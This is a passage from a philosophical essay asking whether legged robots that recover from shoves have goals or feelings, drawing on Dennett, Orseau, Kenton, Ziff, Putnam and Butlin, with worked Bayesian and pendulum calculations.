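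*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Newtonian physics directly explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it keeps the room near the set temperature" are about equally short and equally good descriptions.

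The intentional stance predicts a kicked robot's behavior rather well. A visitor who knows nothing about neural networks can predict that a robot shoved hard to the left will step to the left, just by supposing that it wants to stay up. The same supposition is a poor guide to the behavior of the Unitree H1 that thrashed in July 2025 while its supports held it up. Cix Liv's explanation, that his team ran a full-body policy with the robot's feet off the ground, takes the design stance.

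Critics of Dennett say that he makes goals depend on the observer. An engineer with the network's weights and a fast computer could predict every joint torque without mentioning goals, while the visitor needs them to predict what the robot will do. The robot would then seem to have a goal for the visitor but not for the engineer. Bedau makes related objections to the idea that a thing has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Undiscovered organisms would then have no goals, and caring where a marble ends up would be enough to give it one.

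Bedau's objections don't seriously weaken Dennett's view, because the intentional stance could predict an undiscovered organism's behavior even if no one ever tried it, and caring about a marble doesn't make it easier to predict. The engineer is a harder case. A defender of Dennett can reply that someone who computes only torques will miss that a hundred different shoves all end with the robot on its feet, a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it. But a hundred different pushes also end with the marble at the bottom of the bowl, so the defender needs a way to measure how much talk of goals improves our predictions.

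### Agents, devices and Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues offer such a measure. They compare two ways of predicting a system's outputs from its inputs. A *device* model is a direct mapping, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An *agent* model names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. An observer who starts with even odds then applies Bayes' rule:

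P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or mappings. The evidence favours the agent models if a short list of goals makes the observed behaviour likely and the mappings don't.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device models made its path more than 100 million times as probable as the agent models did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models made its path about 940 times as probable as the device models did. The agent models also gave the higher probability when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so an agent doesn't have to be efficient. But a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, even though,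 as Orseau and colleagues note, one might be tempted to say that it wanted to avoid walls. Viewers feel a similar temptation when a robot scrambles away from a fall.

Orseau and colleagues' measure makes explicit that the result depends on which models the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent if the models allowed for a change of goal, and as a device otherwise. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

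They didn't test any robots, but their remarks on AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, suggest how their argument would apply to a learned balance policy. AlphaGo's policy network responds to the board position, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. A mechanical description of a balance network would also be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to stay upright" is short. A simple rule, such as the one in Raibert's hopping machines, would be closer to the thermostat because its mechanical description fits on one line.

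A marionette shows a weakness in the method. If the observer treats the pulls on the strings as inputs, "it moves as the strings pull it" is an excellent prediction and the marionette counts as a device. If the strings are out of sight, the marionette may look like an agent as it walks across the stage, because the puppeteer is aiming at something. Video of a teleoperated robot with the operator out of frame could mislead an observer in the same way.

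### Swapping the motor commands

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) further criticise this method for considering only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves ideally for stopping the water, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would just sit there. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

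Bennett had described something similar in animals in *Cognitive ethology*, drawing on Charles (not Richard) Taylor. An animal has eating as its goal if it dependably does whatever would lead to its eating, so it kills when killing would get it food and climbs when climbing would. Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of idea into an experiment that tests whether a system changes what it does when someone changes what its actions lead to.

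Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If the ice is so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the ice will then head left in order to end up on the right, which shows that it headed right before because of where that would take it.

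One can do the same to a robot, at least in thought, by swapping the wires so that each leg receives the commands for the other. If someone then pushes the robot to the right, its controller commands the right leg to press down harder to bring the body back, but the left leg receives the command and tips the robot further over.

A rough calculation shows how bad this is. In the pendulum model used for the capture point, gravity accelerates the body away from the foot at (g/h) × x, with x its horizontal distance from the foot. Add a correction that pushes back in proportion to x, with strength k, and leave damping aside:

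normal wiring: acceleration = (g/h − k) × x

swapped wiring: acceleration = (g/h + k) × x

For a body 0.9 metres up, g/h is about 10.9 per second squared. If k is 20, the normal robot accelerates back towards upright at 9.1 × x. The swapped robot accelerates away from upright at 30.9 × x, so it falls faster than it would with no correction. Its lean soon grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.18 seconds, compared with every 0.30 seconds without correction.

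With a *fixed controller*, the robot falls the same way however many times someone stands it up and pushes it. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermostat that likewise doesn't adapt when someone alters its heater to cool the room, so by their definition it isn't an agent. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't one either, if its weights no longer change after training.

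A *policy that adapts while it runs* would probably fall at first too. But if it keeps adjusting itself to the effects of its commands, it can detect that the legs have been swapped and start sending each command to the other side. People learning to reverse a car with a trailer turn the wheel the wrong way at first, see the trailer swing out, and learn to steer against their habit. A robot that adapted in this way would meet the definition.

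The training process can also meet the criterion. If engineers swap the legs in the simulator and run the training again, commands that tip the robot over will score badly, and the process will produce a network that works with the new wiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but not the network it produces. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

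However, their definition requires that the system be able to detect the change. If someone swaps the wires on the real robot but leaves the simulator alone, training will produce the same network as before. Strictly speaking, the training process pursues a high score in simulation. It takes engineers who notice the real robot falling over to connect that score to how the robot performs in the laboratory.

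The line between a fixed policy and an adaptive one is also sometimes unclear. Suppose engineers train a network on both wirings and give it a memory of its recent commands and their results. Its weights never change after training, but after a bad first step it could use that memory to detect which wiring it has and adjust its commands. It is hard to say whether this network adapts or merely follows one fixed rule that covers both cases.

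The swap is a much harder test than a shove. The torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues took as a model of purpose would fail it, because with its rudder cables crossed it would veer away from the ship and never correct itself. The torpedo may still have had a goal when its cables were in order, since Nagel required persistence only within limits, and every system has some disturbance that defeats it. The swap shows why the robot steps to the left. A fixed controller issues that command because stepping left helped when someone designed or trained the controller, whether or not it still helps. A viewer who says that the robot steps "in order to" stay up is right about the history of the movement, but may be wrong if she means that the robot is choosing the step for its effect.

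### Choosing a frame of reference

The swap gives one result for the trained network and another for the network together with its training, so it matters where we draw the boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true of agency in general. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They claim that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on prior choices, which together make up a *reference frame*. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that the results of their own method depend on which variables the modeller includes.

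A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, unless we have a principle for ruling out such goals. Whether a policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive depends on whether any change in its output counts as adapting, or only a change in its rule. The network trained on both wirings raises the same difficulty.

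Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and say they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. The speed of a passenger walking down a train depends on whether we measure it against the carriage or the track, but we need the speed relative to the carriage to work out when the passenger will reach the dining car. Similarly, someone who asks whether the robot *in the video* has a goal is asking about the machine with the software it had that day. Someone who wants to know how next year's robots will cope with wet floors has good reason to include the engineers and their simulator. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention usefulness for prediction, in Dennett's spirit, as one possible principle.

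Later work mostly deals with language models, but some of it applies to robots. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reviews a 2025 measure that separates how goal-directed a system is from how well it performs, by accounting for the system's capabilities. A robot with weak motors may fall often and still be doing everything it can to stay up. The paper also warns that behavioural experiments can identify a system's goal only under strong assumptions, such as that the system pursues the goal optimally.

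The paper's approach is to search inside the model for representations that bear on the goal, and engineers could do something similar with a balance network. The network that moves the H1-2 never receives the capture point as an input, but it may have learned to compute something like it. Finding that quantity inside the network would be better evidence of a goal than seeing the robot recover from another kick.

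When we apply these tests to the simpler machines and the marionette as well, most of the verdicts go beyond anything their authors wrote:

| Test | Roly-poly toy | Marionette | Passive walker | Fixed feedback controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active behaviour under negative feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | No: the push supplies the energy | No: the puppeteer supplies the energy and the corrections | No: the slope supplies the energy | Yes | Yes |
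| Persistence and plasticity (Nagel's two marks) | Yes, like the marble | Only for hanging straight down | Yes, after small bumps | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Behaviour that benefits someone (Bedau) | Perhaps, if a child enjoys it | Only as part of the puppeteer's performance | Only if someone has a use for its walk | Yes: the robot's users | Yes: the robot's users |
| Intentional stance, as formalised by Orseau and colleagues | Device | Device, if the pulls on the strings count as inputs | Device | Close to a tie if the rule is simple | Probably an agent |
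| Change of policy when actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No, though the puppeteer would change | No | No, though its designers would change it | Not if frozen; yes if it adapts while running, or if we include its training |
| Choice of frame that matters most (Abel and colleagues) | Whether coming to rest counts as reaching a goal | Whether the boundary takes in the puppeteer | Whether a steady walk counts as a goal | Whether fixed reactions count as adapting | Whether the boundary takes in the training |

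## Puppets: whether the movements are the robot's own

The puppet objection can mean that an operator is controlling the robot while it recovers, or that its engineers decided beforehand what it would do. Either can be true of a robot without the other.

### An operator at the controls

As an objection about live control, the argument goes:

1. An operator's decisions, made from moment to moment, produce the robot's recovery.
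2. When a person's decisions produce a thing's movement in this way, the movement is that person's and not the thing's own.
3. A movement that is not the robot's own is no evidence that the robot is an agent or feels anything.
4. So the robot's recovery is no evidence of either.

Premise 1 is about a particular robot on a particular day, and a video often isn't enough to tell whether it's true. On the weekend of 6 December 2025, Tesla held an event called "Autonomy Visualized" in Miami, where one of its Optimus humanoids handed out bottles of water. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a video in which the robot knocked some bottles off the desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. To some viewers, the gesture looked like a person taking off a virtual-reality headset, which would mean that the robot was copying an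 operator who had stopped work.

Nobody has confirmed this. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the cause is unknown and that Tesla did not immediately respond to questions, but Electrek (2025) concluded that Tesla apparently still relied on teleoperation in its demonstrations. That is plausible because people had apparently controlled some of the Optimus robots at Tesla's robotaxi event the year before, and at least one robot there announced that a human was assisting it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that no one was controlling an Optimus at a different event, a film premiere in October 2025 where it did kung fu.

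The robot may instead have learned the gesture from its training data. Tesla has trained its robots with workers who wear headsets and motion-capture suits. If some of the recordings continued until the worker took the headset off, a network trained on them might reproduce that gesture with no one at the controls. This is also speculation, but it shows how a robot's movement can come from a person who isn't controlling it at the time.

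Even if an operator raised the robot's hands, the operator may not have controlled its balance. If Optimus keeps its own balance under teleoperation, as Atlas does, the operator supplied the gesture and the robot's own controller failed to compensate for it. The puppet objection would then apply only to the arm movements.

An operator would usually be too slow to do the balancing anyway. People take roughly 0.2 seconds to react to something they see. If the link adds 0.1 seconds, the correction arrives 0.3 seconds late. In that time, the lean in the earlier pendulum example grows by a factor of about 2.7, whereas it grows by only about 7% between one of the H1-2's commands and the next. A harness that passes the robot's tilt on to the operator might help, but someone who only watches through a headset can do little about a hard shove.

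Cutting the link between operator and robot is a practical way to find out where the corrections come from. A marionette drops when someone cuts its strings, but a teleoperated robot with its own balance controller can stay on its feet and still step when someone pushes it, unless engineers have programmed it to sit down when it loses contact. If the robot can recover with the link cut, premise 1 is false of its recovery, even if the operator was controlling its hands.

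The location of the controller does not always determine whose movement it is. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a future in which people's brains are removed for cleaning and go on controlling their bodies by radio. If the radio failed, the body would drop like a marionette, but its movements until then would have been the person's own. Similarly, engineers can move a robot's balance software from its torso to a computer on a nearby desk without making its recovery from a stumble anyone else's. A puppeteer is different because she is separate from the puppet and has her own reasons for making it stumble.

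So premise 2 is plausible for people such as puppeteers, but it does not extend to every controller outside the body. Even a person's control can be partial. In *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues discuss living rodents that might be described as remote-controlled. An operator can choose where such an animal turns while its own nervous system keeps it on its feet.

Premise 3 holds only as a claim about evidence. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes Susan Wolf's comparison of her programmed android with a human being whose thoughts and movements a magician completely controls. Wolf concluded that her android could not be a responsible agent. The magician's victim might not be one either, but he could still be in pain. If the magician makes him scream, the scream is not evidence either way, because the magician could have made him scream whether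 or not he was in pain.

### The computer on Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke combined remote control with preparation in advance. His Martian marionette has a human-looking body that receives its movements by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer holds an enormous list that pairs each possible history of stimulation with what a human being would do next, and it simply looks up the entry. The body behaves like a person, but Peacocke held that it has no thoughts of its own. (A real one would also fall over when pushed, because a radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive.)

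The list of answers seems to disqualify the marionette, and the computer's distance from the body matters little. If the Martians put the computer inside the body's skull, it would still only be looking up answers, and a person whose brain was on Mars would still be thinking. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends the general claim that two systems could respond identically to everything, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because of how they process information.

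No balance controller could work from such a list. Suppose that a robot measures only its tilt, that the reading can take 100 values, and that the robot takes it 50 times during a one-second stagger. The number of possible histories is

100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually put at about 10⁸⁰. A real controller instead calculates each command from a few recent readings. Peacocke's example is therefore a poor model of how Spot or Atlas stays up, although both might fail to have thoughts for other reasons.

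*Minds and Material Composition* describes neurons controlled like a marionette. A master computer is connected to them by "control filaments" and makes each one fire at the right moment. Each neuron behaves normally, but the neurons send no signals to one another. In a legged robot, by contrast, sensors, software and motors affect one another through feedback. That is a reason to call the recovery the robot's own in a modest, mechanical sense. It doesn't show that the robot has a mind, since a thermostat and its heater form the same kind of loop.

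### Movements settled in advance

Against a robot that moves without an operator, the objection takes a different form:

1. The robot's designers settled in advance how it would respond to a push.
2. When designers settle in advance how a thing will respond, the response is theirs and not the thing's own.
3. A response that is not the robot's own is no evidence that the robot is an agent or feels anything.
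4. So the robot's recovery is no evidence of either.

In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined a machine that cries out that it is being hurt when someone touches it in a certain place. Most people would agree that the cry is no sign of pain, because the maker has connected the spot to the cry, like a button to a doorbell. Descartes thought that people could tell such machines from humans. The machines could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to them, and they could not cope with all the situations that human reason can handle, because they would need a separate arrangement of parts for each.

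A robot that recovers from unrehearsed pushes does better than the crying machine, but only at staying upright, and it falls far short of what Descartes demanded. His test doesn't help separate robots from dogs, though, because dogs fail it too, and Descartes thought animals were machines.

Premise 1 could mean that the designers chose every movement or only that they chose the rule that produces the movements. Putnam used this difference against the phonograph-record argument. He granted that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail. But he asked readers to imagine a robot that starts out as helpless as a newborn and grows up among people. If it one day makes up a joke, the programmer invented the system that eventually produced the joke, not the joke itself.

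Atlas's earlier dance routines, prepared in advance, somewhat resembled a library of stored movements. The H1-2's recoveries resemble one less, because Poddar and colleagues could not have listed where the robot would put its foot after every possible shove. But the network also differs from Putnam's child-robot, because it did all its learning before anyone pushed the real machine, and the same inputs will produce the same command tomorrow. Premise 1 is therefore true of the rule that generates the steps, though false of the particular steps.

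An objector can accept this and say that a rule is enough. *Machine Intentions* argues that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. Surprise is indeed a poor test of whether behaviour is the machine's own, since a gambler can't predict how dice will land, yet dice don't make decisions.

Putnam's more important reply is to premise 2. Such arguments rely on robots being artefacts whose makers selected their behaviour beforehand. He pointed out that we might discover that superintelligent creators had made us too, and had anticipated everything we would ever say. If being designed and predictable ruled out consciousness, it would follow that we had never been conscious. Someone with a toothache would have good reason to reject that conclusion, so she should also reject the principle that leads to it. The philosopher William Lycan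 has a similar "goose-gander thesis", according to which any objection to experience in machines applies equally to experience in human beings.

This reply works better for feeling than for agency. A toothache hurts no matter who designed the tooth, but some people would say that if a creator had settled all of a person's choices, those choices were never really her own. Others would say that a choice is a person's own if it comes from her reasons, wherever she got them. We have no reason to take up that dispute over a legged robot's balance controller, because nothing in its published design suggests that it weighs reasons for staying up.

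Putnam's reply also doesn't show that robots are conscious. He was discussing Oscar, an imaginary robot that obeys the same psychological laws as a human being and so resembles us far more than Spot does. Even for Oscar, he thought the arguments in favour of consciousness were "just about nonexistent".

### Ziff on programming and on life

The philosopher Paul Ziff argued in "The Feelings of Robots" (1959) that no robot could feel anything. One of his arguments is about programming and another is about life. They are easy to confuse because both lead to the same conclusion, but only the first is a form of the puppet objection.

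*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) sets out Ziff's argument from programming, which holds that what a robot does depends on the whim of whoever makes it. Its makers could have it act tired after lifting a feather, or cry out as if in pain when someone caresses it. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them.

His point applies to balance. If Poddar and colleagues had reversed the signs of the height and falling terms in their reward, training would have favoured networks that got the robot onto the floor quickly. A viewer might then have thought the robot was desperate to lie down. The body would be the same, and the apparent desire would differ only because the engineers had chosen a different reward.

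Putnam considered a similar argument, that a robot has no real character because someone could reprogram it to behave in the opposite way. He compared reprogramming to a brain operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen but leaves him able to learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal. The patient would still be a person with a character. Putnam thought that if the robot Oscar's psychology is like ours, someone could reprogram Oscar only as much as they could reprogram us.

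Putnam gave a similar answer to the philosopher Kurt Baier, who had argued that robots could not have intrinsically pleasant or painful states. Baier said that an engineer could always rewire a robot so that the state that had made it act pleased made it act hurt. Putnam replied that this might be impossible if the state involved the organisation of the whole brain. That is a fair reply about Oscar, but engineers can replace Spot's balance software in an update without changing anything else about the machine. Ziff's worry about the makers' whim is therefore more serious for existing legged robots than for the robots Putnam had in mind.

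The argument from life applies to a robot regardless of who chose its movements. Ziff held that "only living creatures can literally have feelings", and that a robot is a mechanism, which can break down but cannot die. This was a point about language: "the robot feels tired", meant literally, would be a contradiction. If biologists designed a puppy from its genes up and chose each of its reflexes, the argument from programming would count against treating its yelp as a sign of feeling, but the argument from life would not. For a walking machine that came together by accident in a scrapyard, only the argument from life would apply.

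J. J. C. Smart answered Ziff in April 1959 in a two-page note, *Professor Ziff on robots*. He asked readers to suppose that the creation story in Genesis is literally true. Adam and Eve would then be artefacts, but we would hardly conclude that they had no feelings. This is a good answer to the view that nothing manufactured can feel. It is less effective against Ziff's claim that only living things can feel, because Ziff could reply that Adam and Eve were alive, even though they were manufactured.

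Putnam addressed the claim about life more directly. He reports a conversation in which Ziff described something that looks and grows like a flower but turns out to be full of gears and tiny furnaces. We would call it a clever mechanism rather than an unusual plant, which suggests that structure decides what is alive. Putnam replied that structure matters so much here because plants don't do much. If something behaves like an animal, the organisation of its behaviour should count as well. He imagined two artificial people with the same psychology, one made of soft material like protoplasm and the other of hardware. It would be odd if the meaning of the word "alive" were enough to make the soft one conscious and the other not.

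Long (1994), in *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel*, tried to base Ziff's claim on more than the use of words by arguing that inanimate mechanisms cannot behave in a genuinely active and purposive way. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* contrasts a struggling fly with a clockwork-like beetle that runs on a watch battery. We see the fly as trying to escape because we know what flies need and avoid. Once we realise that the beetle is artificial, its wriggling no longer suggests pain to us, however realistic it is. Okamoto (2018), in *The "Feeling of Robots" debate*, notes that Ziff's argument does not rely on any particular technology, so replacing the beetle's mechanism with a neural network would not by itself answer it.

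The beetle example relies on our reaction to learning how the beetle works, and that reaction may mislead us. Adleberg argues in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged* that we are unlikely to understand a system as an agent when we understand it as a mechanism. If so, learning about the battery could stop us from seeing a mind in the beetle whether or not it had one. A detailed account of the fly's nerves and muscles might have the same effect. To do more than report that reaction, an objector needs to show that the robot's movement is bad evidence of a mind.

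### A recovery that would happen anyway

The puppet objection is most convincing as an argument about evidence. Engineers built the robot to recover from pushes, so it would recover whether or not it was afraid. Its recovery doesn't help us tell a frightened robot from one that feels nothing. This argument holds even if the movements are the robot's own and an artefact could feel.

Bayes' rule shows how much a recovery should change a viewer's mind:

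P(fear | recovery) = P(recovery | fear) × P(fear) / [P(recovery | fear) × P(fear) + P(recovery | no fear) × P(no fear)]

Suppose that before the kick a viewer gives a 1% probability to the robot's being afraid when someone knocks it off balance. This figure is only for illustration. If the robot would recover 95% of the time either way, the calculation gives

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.01

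and the viewer should stay at 1%. Now suppose that fear would help a little, so that the robot would recover 95% of the time with it and 90% without it:

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0105

The probability rises from 1% to about 1.05%. It would take 85 recoveries in a row to bring the viewer to even odds if each were independent evidence, but they are not. After the first few, the viewer has learned that the controller is good, and a good controller makes the next recovery likely with or without fear.

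A viewer who knows nothing about how the robot works might think that a machine without fear would recover only 30% of the time, because she supposes that catching oneself takes concern about falling. On those figures, one recovery would raise her estimate that the robot has fear from 1% to about 3%. Learning about the balance controller should then bring her estimate most of the way back down, since it gives her a reason to expect the recovery without fear. So an explanation of the mechanism can legitimately change her opinion, apart from the psychological effect that Adleberg describes.

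A robot would give much better evidence of fear if, after the kicks, it kept away from the man with the hockey stick, although nothing in its training or programming favoured avoiding people. If this behaviour were 60% likely in a frightened robot and 3% likely in one without fear, it would raise the probability of fear from 1% to about 17%. It would be poor evidence if engineers had trained the robot to avoid the man. For the same reason, the entertainment robot that acts shy at its operator's command gives even weaker evidence of feeling than Spot's stagger. Its makers wanted it to look shy, whereas Spot's engineers wanted it to stay up and its look of distress was a by-product.

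If the likelihoods are equal, the viewer keeps whatever probability she started with, and this version of the objection does not establish what that should be. If she starts at 20%, she stays at 20% after watching the kick, because the robot's recovery gives her no reason to become more or less confident. Ziff's argument from life would in effect set the starting probability at zero, since a contradiction cannot be true, and no behaviour could then raise it.

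The calculation also doesn't count against the robot's having a goal in the modest sense. Dependably returning upright after different pushes is most of what it means to behave in a goal-directed way, so it makes little sense to say that the robot would recover just as reliably if its behaviour were not goal-directed. Fear, by contrast, would be something beyond the recovery. How strongly the recovery supports a claim of agency depends on whether minimal agency requires more than such behaviour. If it does, we need separate evidence of whatever else it requires.

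### Evolution and the dog on the ice

A defender of the robot can reply that evolution also shaped animals to recover their balance. Dog ancestors that could catch themselves when they slipped had more surviving offspring, so a dog that skids on ice would scramble whether or not it was afraid. If the evidential argument defeats the inference about the robot, it should also defeat the inference about the dog, yet most people are confident that dogs can be frightened.

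The objector should accept that a quick recovery is weak evidence of fear in dogs too, as it is in a person who trips on a kerb. But we have other evidence about the dog. Its brain is built on the same general plan as ours, we know that we are sometimes afraid of falling, and the dog may flatten its ears or refuse to go back on the ice. Someone who is 90% sure for reasons like these that the dog is frightened can disregard the recovery and still be 90% sure. Our estimate for the robot started at 1% because we had no comparable evidence about it.

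Fear may also have evolved to keep animals on their feet. It acts too slowly to guide a dog's paw in the first fraction of a second after a slip, but it can make the dog tread carefully for the rest of the walk and avoid the pond next time. A dog without fear might therefore behave differently over a winter, even if it scrambled the same way on the first day. Spot doesn't learn from its own slips in this way, so we don't have this evidence of fear for the robot.

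Nobody put fear into the robot, but the comparison with evolution shows that this doesn't prove it can't be afraid, since nobody put fear into dogs either. Reinforcement learning, like natural selection, keeps what works without specifying how it should work, so engineers can't rule out every unexpected process in a trained network just by reading the reward formula. But they know that this kind of recovery doesn't require fear, because Raibert's hopping machines managed it with a one-line rule.

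## Goals of one's own, and an account of them

A legged robot computes its own corrections, but its makers decided that it should stay upright. It may be like a taxi driver who works out every turn of a journey to a destination the passenger chose. Whether staying upright is also the *robot's* goal depends on what it takes to have a goal, and people who argue about this mean at least four different things by "having a goal".

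An umbrella has the goal of keeping off rain *by design*, because people make and use it for that. A car's navigation system has a goal *by representation*, because it stores a destination and works out a route to it. A tomato plant *has a stake* in getting water, because it dies without any. A man who has given up sugar on his doctor's advice can *give an account* of his goal. He can say what he is avoiding and why, and he may change his mind if his next blood test is clear. A thing can have a goal in one of these ways and not in another. The navigation system loses nothing if the car never arrives, and the plant needs water without, as far as anyone knows, representing it.

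### Goals that come from a maker

The umbrella has a *derived goal*, meaning that it has the goal only because someone designed it or uses it for that end. Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the goals of AI systems are also derived from people. She allows that such a system can have minimal agency and set its own sub-goals, but these serve larger goals that people chose. One of her examples is a Mars rover that learns to explore better and then falls into a hole. No engineer told it to go there, but the fall is a failure because the engineers wanted it to explore. By the same reasoning, a robot's step to the left serves the sub-goal of staying upright, which in turn serves the goal of the people who want boxes moved.

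Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility. If we describe only what the machine learned and did, nobody seems answerable for the harm it causes, whereas its goals can be traced to the people who designed and approved it. That is a good reason to consider the makers' responsibility when a robot falls on someone, but it doesn't show that the robot lacks the goal of staying upright. A removal firm is liable when one of its workers drops a piano, but the worker was still trying to hold on to it. Goals can also start with one person and become another's. A girl may take up the violin because her parents insist, and ten years later practise because she wants to play well.

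Dennett tried to show that we can't dismiss a machine's goals as derived without dismissing our own. He asked readers to imagine wanting to see the 25th century. The only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401, and something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for more than 400 years. A fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger by itself, and it may have to bargain with other people's robots for scarce supplies. It works out new goals as its situation changes, and some of them may be bad for the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

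Dennett expected philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor to say that even this robot has only derived goals, because everything it does goes back to the sleeper's purpose. He replied that the same reasoning would make our own goals derived, because our bodies are what the biologist Richard Dawkins called survival machines, which natural selection built to preserve genes. Yet when people take vows of celibacy, we still consider the vows their own, even though they do nothing to pass on those people's genes.

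A critic can object that the sleeper had a purpose, but genes have none and natural selection foresees nothing, so our goals had no earlier goal to derive from. Dennett acknowledged the difference but thought that natural selection could still favour a design for a reason, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being surprised that philosophers had dismissed or ignored this suggestion from "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But someone can accept the biology and still deny that natural selection gives anything a goal.

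Dennett concluded that human goals are derived too. One could also conclude that a derived goal can become a thing's own. On either view, having a designer isn't enough to set the robot apart from us. The case for a robot having its own goals is still much weaker for Spot, whose balance controller can't form new ones, than for the sleeper's robot, which goes on forming them for centuries and can turn against the purpose it was built for.

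Dennett's simpler example of a vending machine is closer to Spot. The machine accepts American quarters, and it makes a mistake if it accepts a metal slug. Suppose someone ships it to Panama, which has a coin of the same size, weight and metal, and the new owner uses it for those coins. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

A legged robot's derived goal could change in the same way. Suppose a firm that makes padded flooring buys a robot to test how well its mats cushion a fall. The robot's users now want it to fall, but it keeps catching itself until they switch the controller off or replace it. The controller works to keep the robot upright even though its users want the opposite, so staying upright can't be merely the users' goal.

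### Learning from a score

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned its behaviour. He compares supervised learning, in which the system receives the right answer after each attempt, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives only a score. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, what the system does affects the situation it faces next, so to do well it has to learn actions that lead to higher scores later.

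Butlin's main example is Q-learning, a method in which the system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, Q(next) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a leaning robot takes a step that loses 1 point for effort but brings it to a steady stance with an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the old estimate for the step was 2, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 6. Training therefore raises the estimate for stepping, even though the step lost a point. Balance policies usually learn by other algorithms, but these also credit a step for the later rewards it makes possible.

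According to Butlin, a system has goals and is an agent if it learned its behaviour through a process that is sensitive to later effects of this kind. A network whose weights no longer change still qualifies, because that process explains what it does. (Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, count the training as an agent but not the frozen network.) On Butlin's view, then, the learned controller of Unitree's H1-2 has a goal, but Raibert's hopping machines don't, because an engineer wrote the rule they follow. A controller that only plans ahead with a model supplied by its programmers doesn't qualify either.

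Engineers sometimes train one network by reinforcement learning and then use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. Butlin accepts that such a copy is not an agent. The odd result is that two robots could take identical steps after identical kicks, yet only one of them would have a goal. Butlin accepts this kind of result because he thinks agency depends on a thing's history. He would also deny that an exact replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, was an agent at first. Anyone who thinks the replica could pursue a goal on its first day will want a test based on what the machine is like now.

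It is also unclear how far learning makes the goal the robot's own. Poddar and colleagues wrote the H1-2's reward, and training promoted the total score, of which staying upright was only a part. On Butlin's account, a system's goals are standards by which its behaviour succeeds or fails, and they come from its history of learning. If he is right, the network fails when the robot falls, even if the onlookers were hoping for a fall. That gives the robot a better claim to the goal than the umbrella has, but it doesn't mean that the robot has any idea of what it is trying to do. Butlin says that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

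### A target in the software

A goal might be more clearly the robot's own if the robot represented it. Raibert's rule includes the desired speed as an explicit number. A predictive controller compares its predicted results with a target that engineers have stored in the software. The H1-2's target standing height, by contrast, appeared only in its training reward. Its network may have formed some representation of that target, but nobody programmed one in. So Butlin would exclude the controllers that most plainly represent a goal and include one that may not represent its goal at all.

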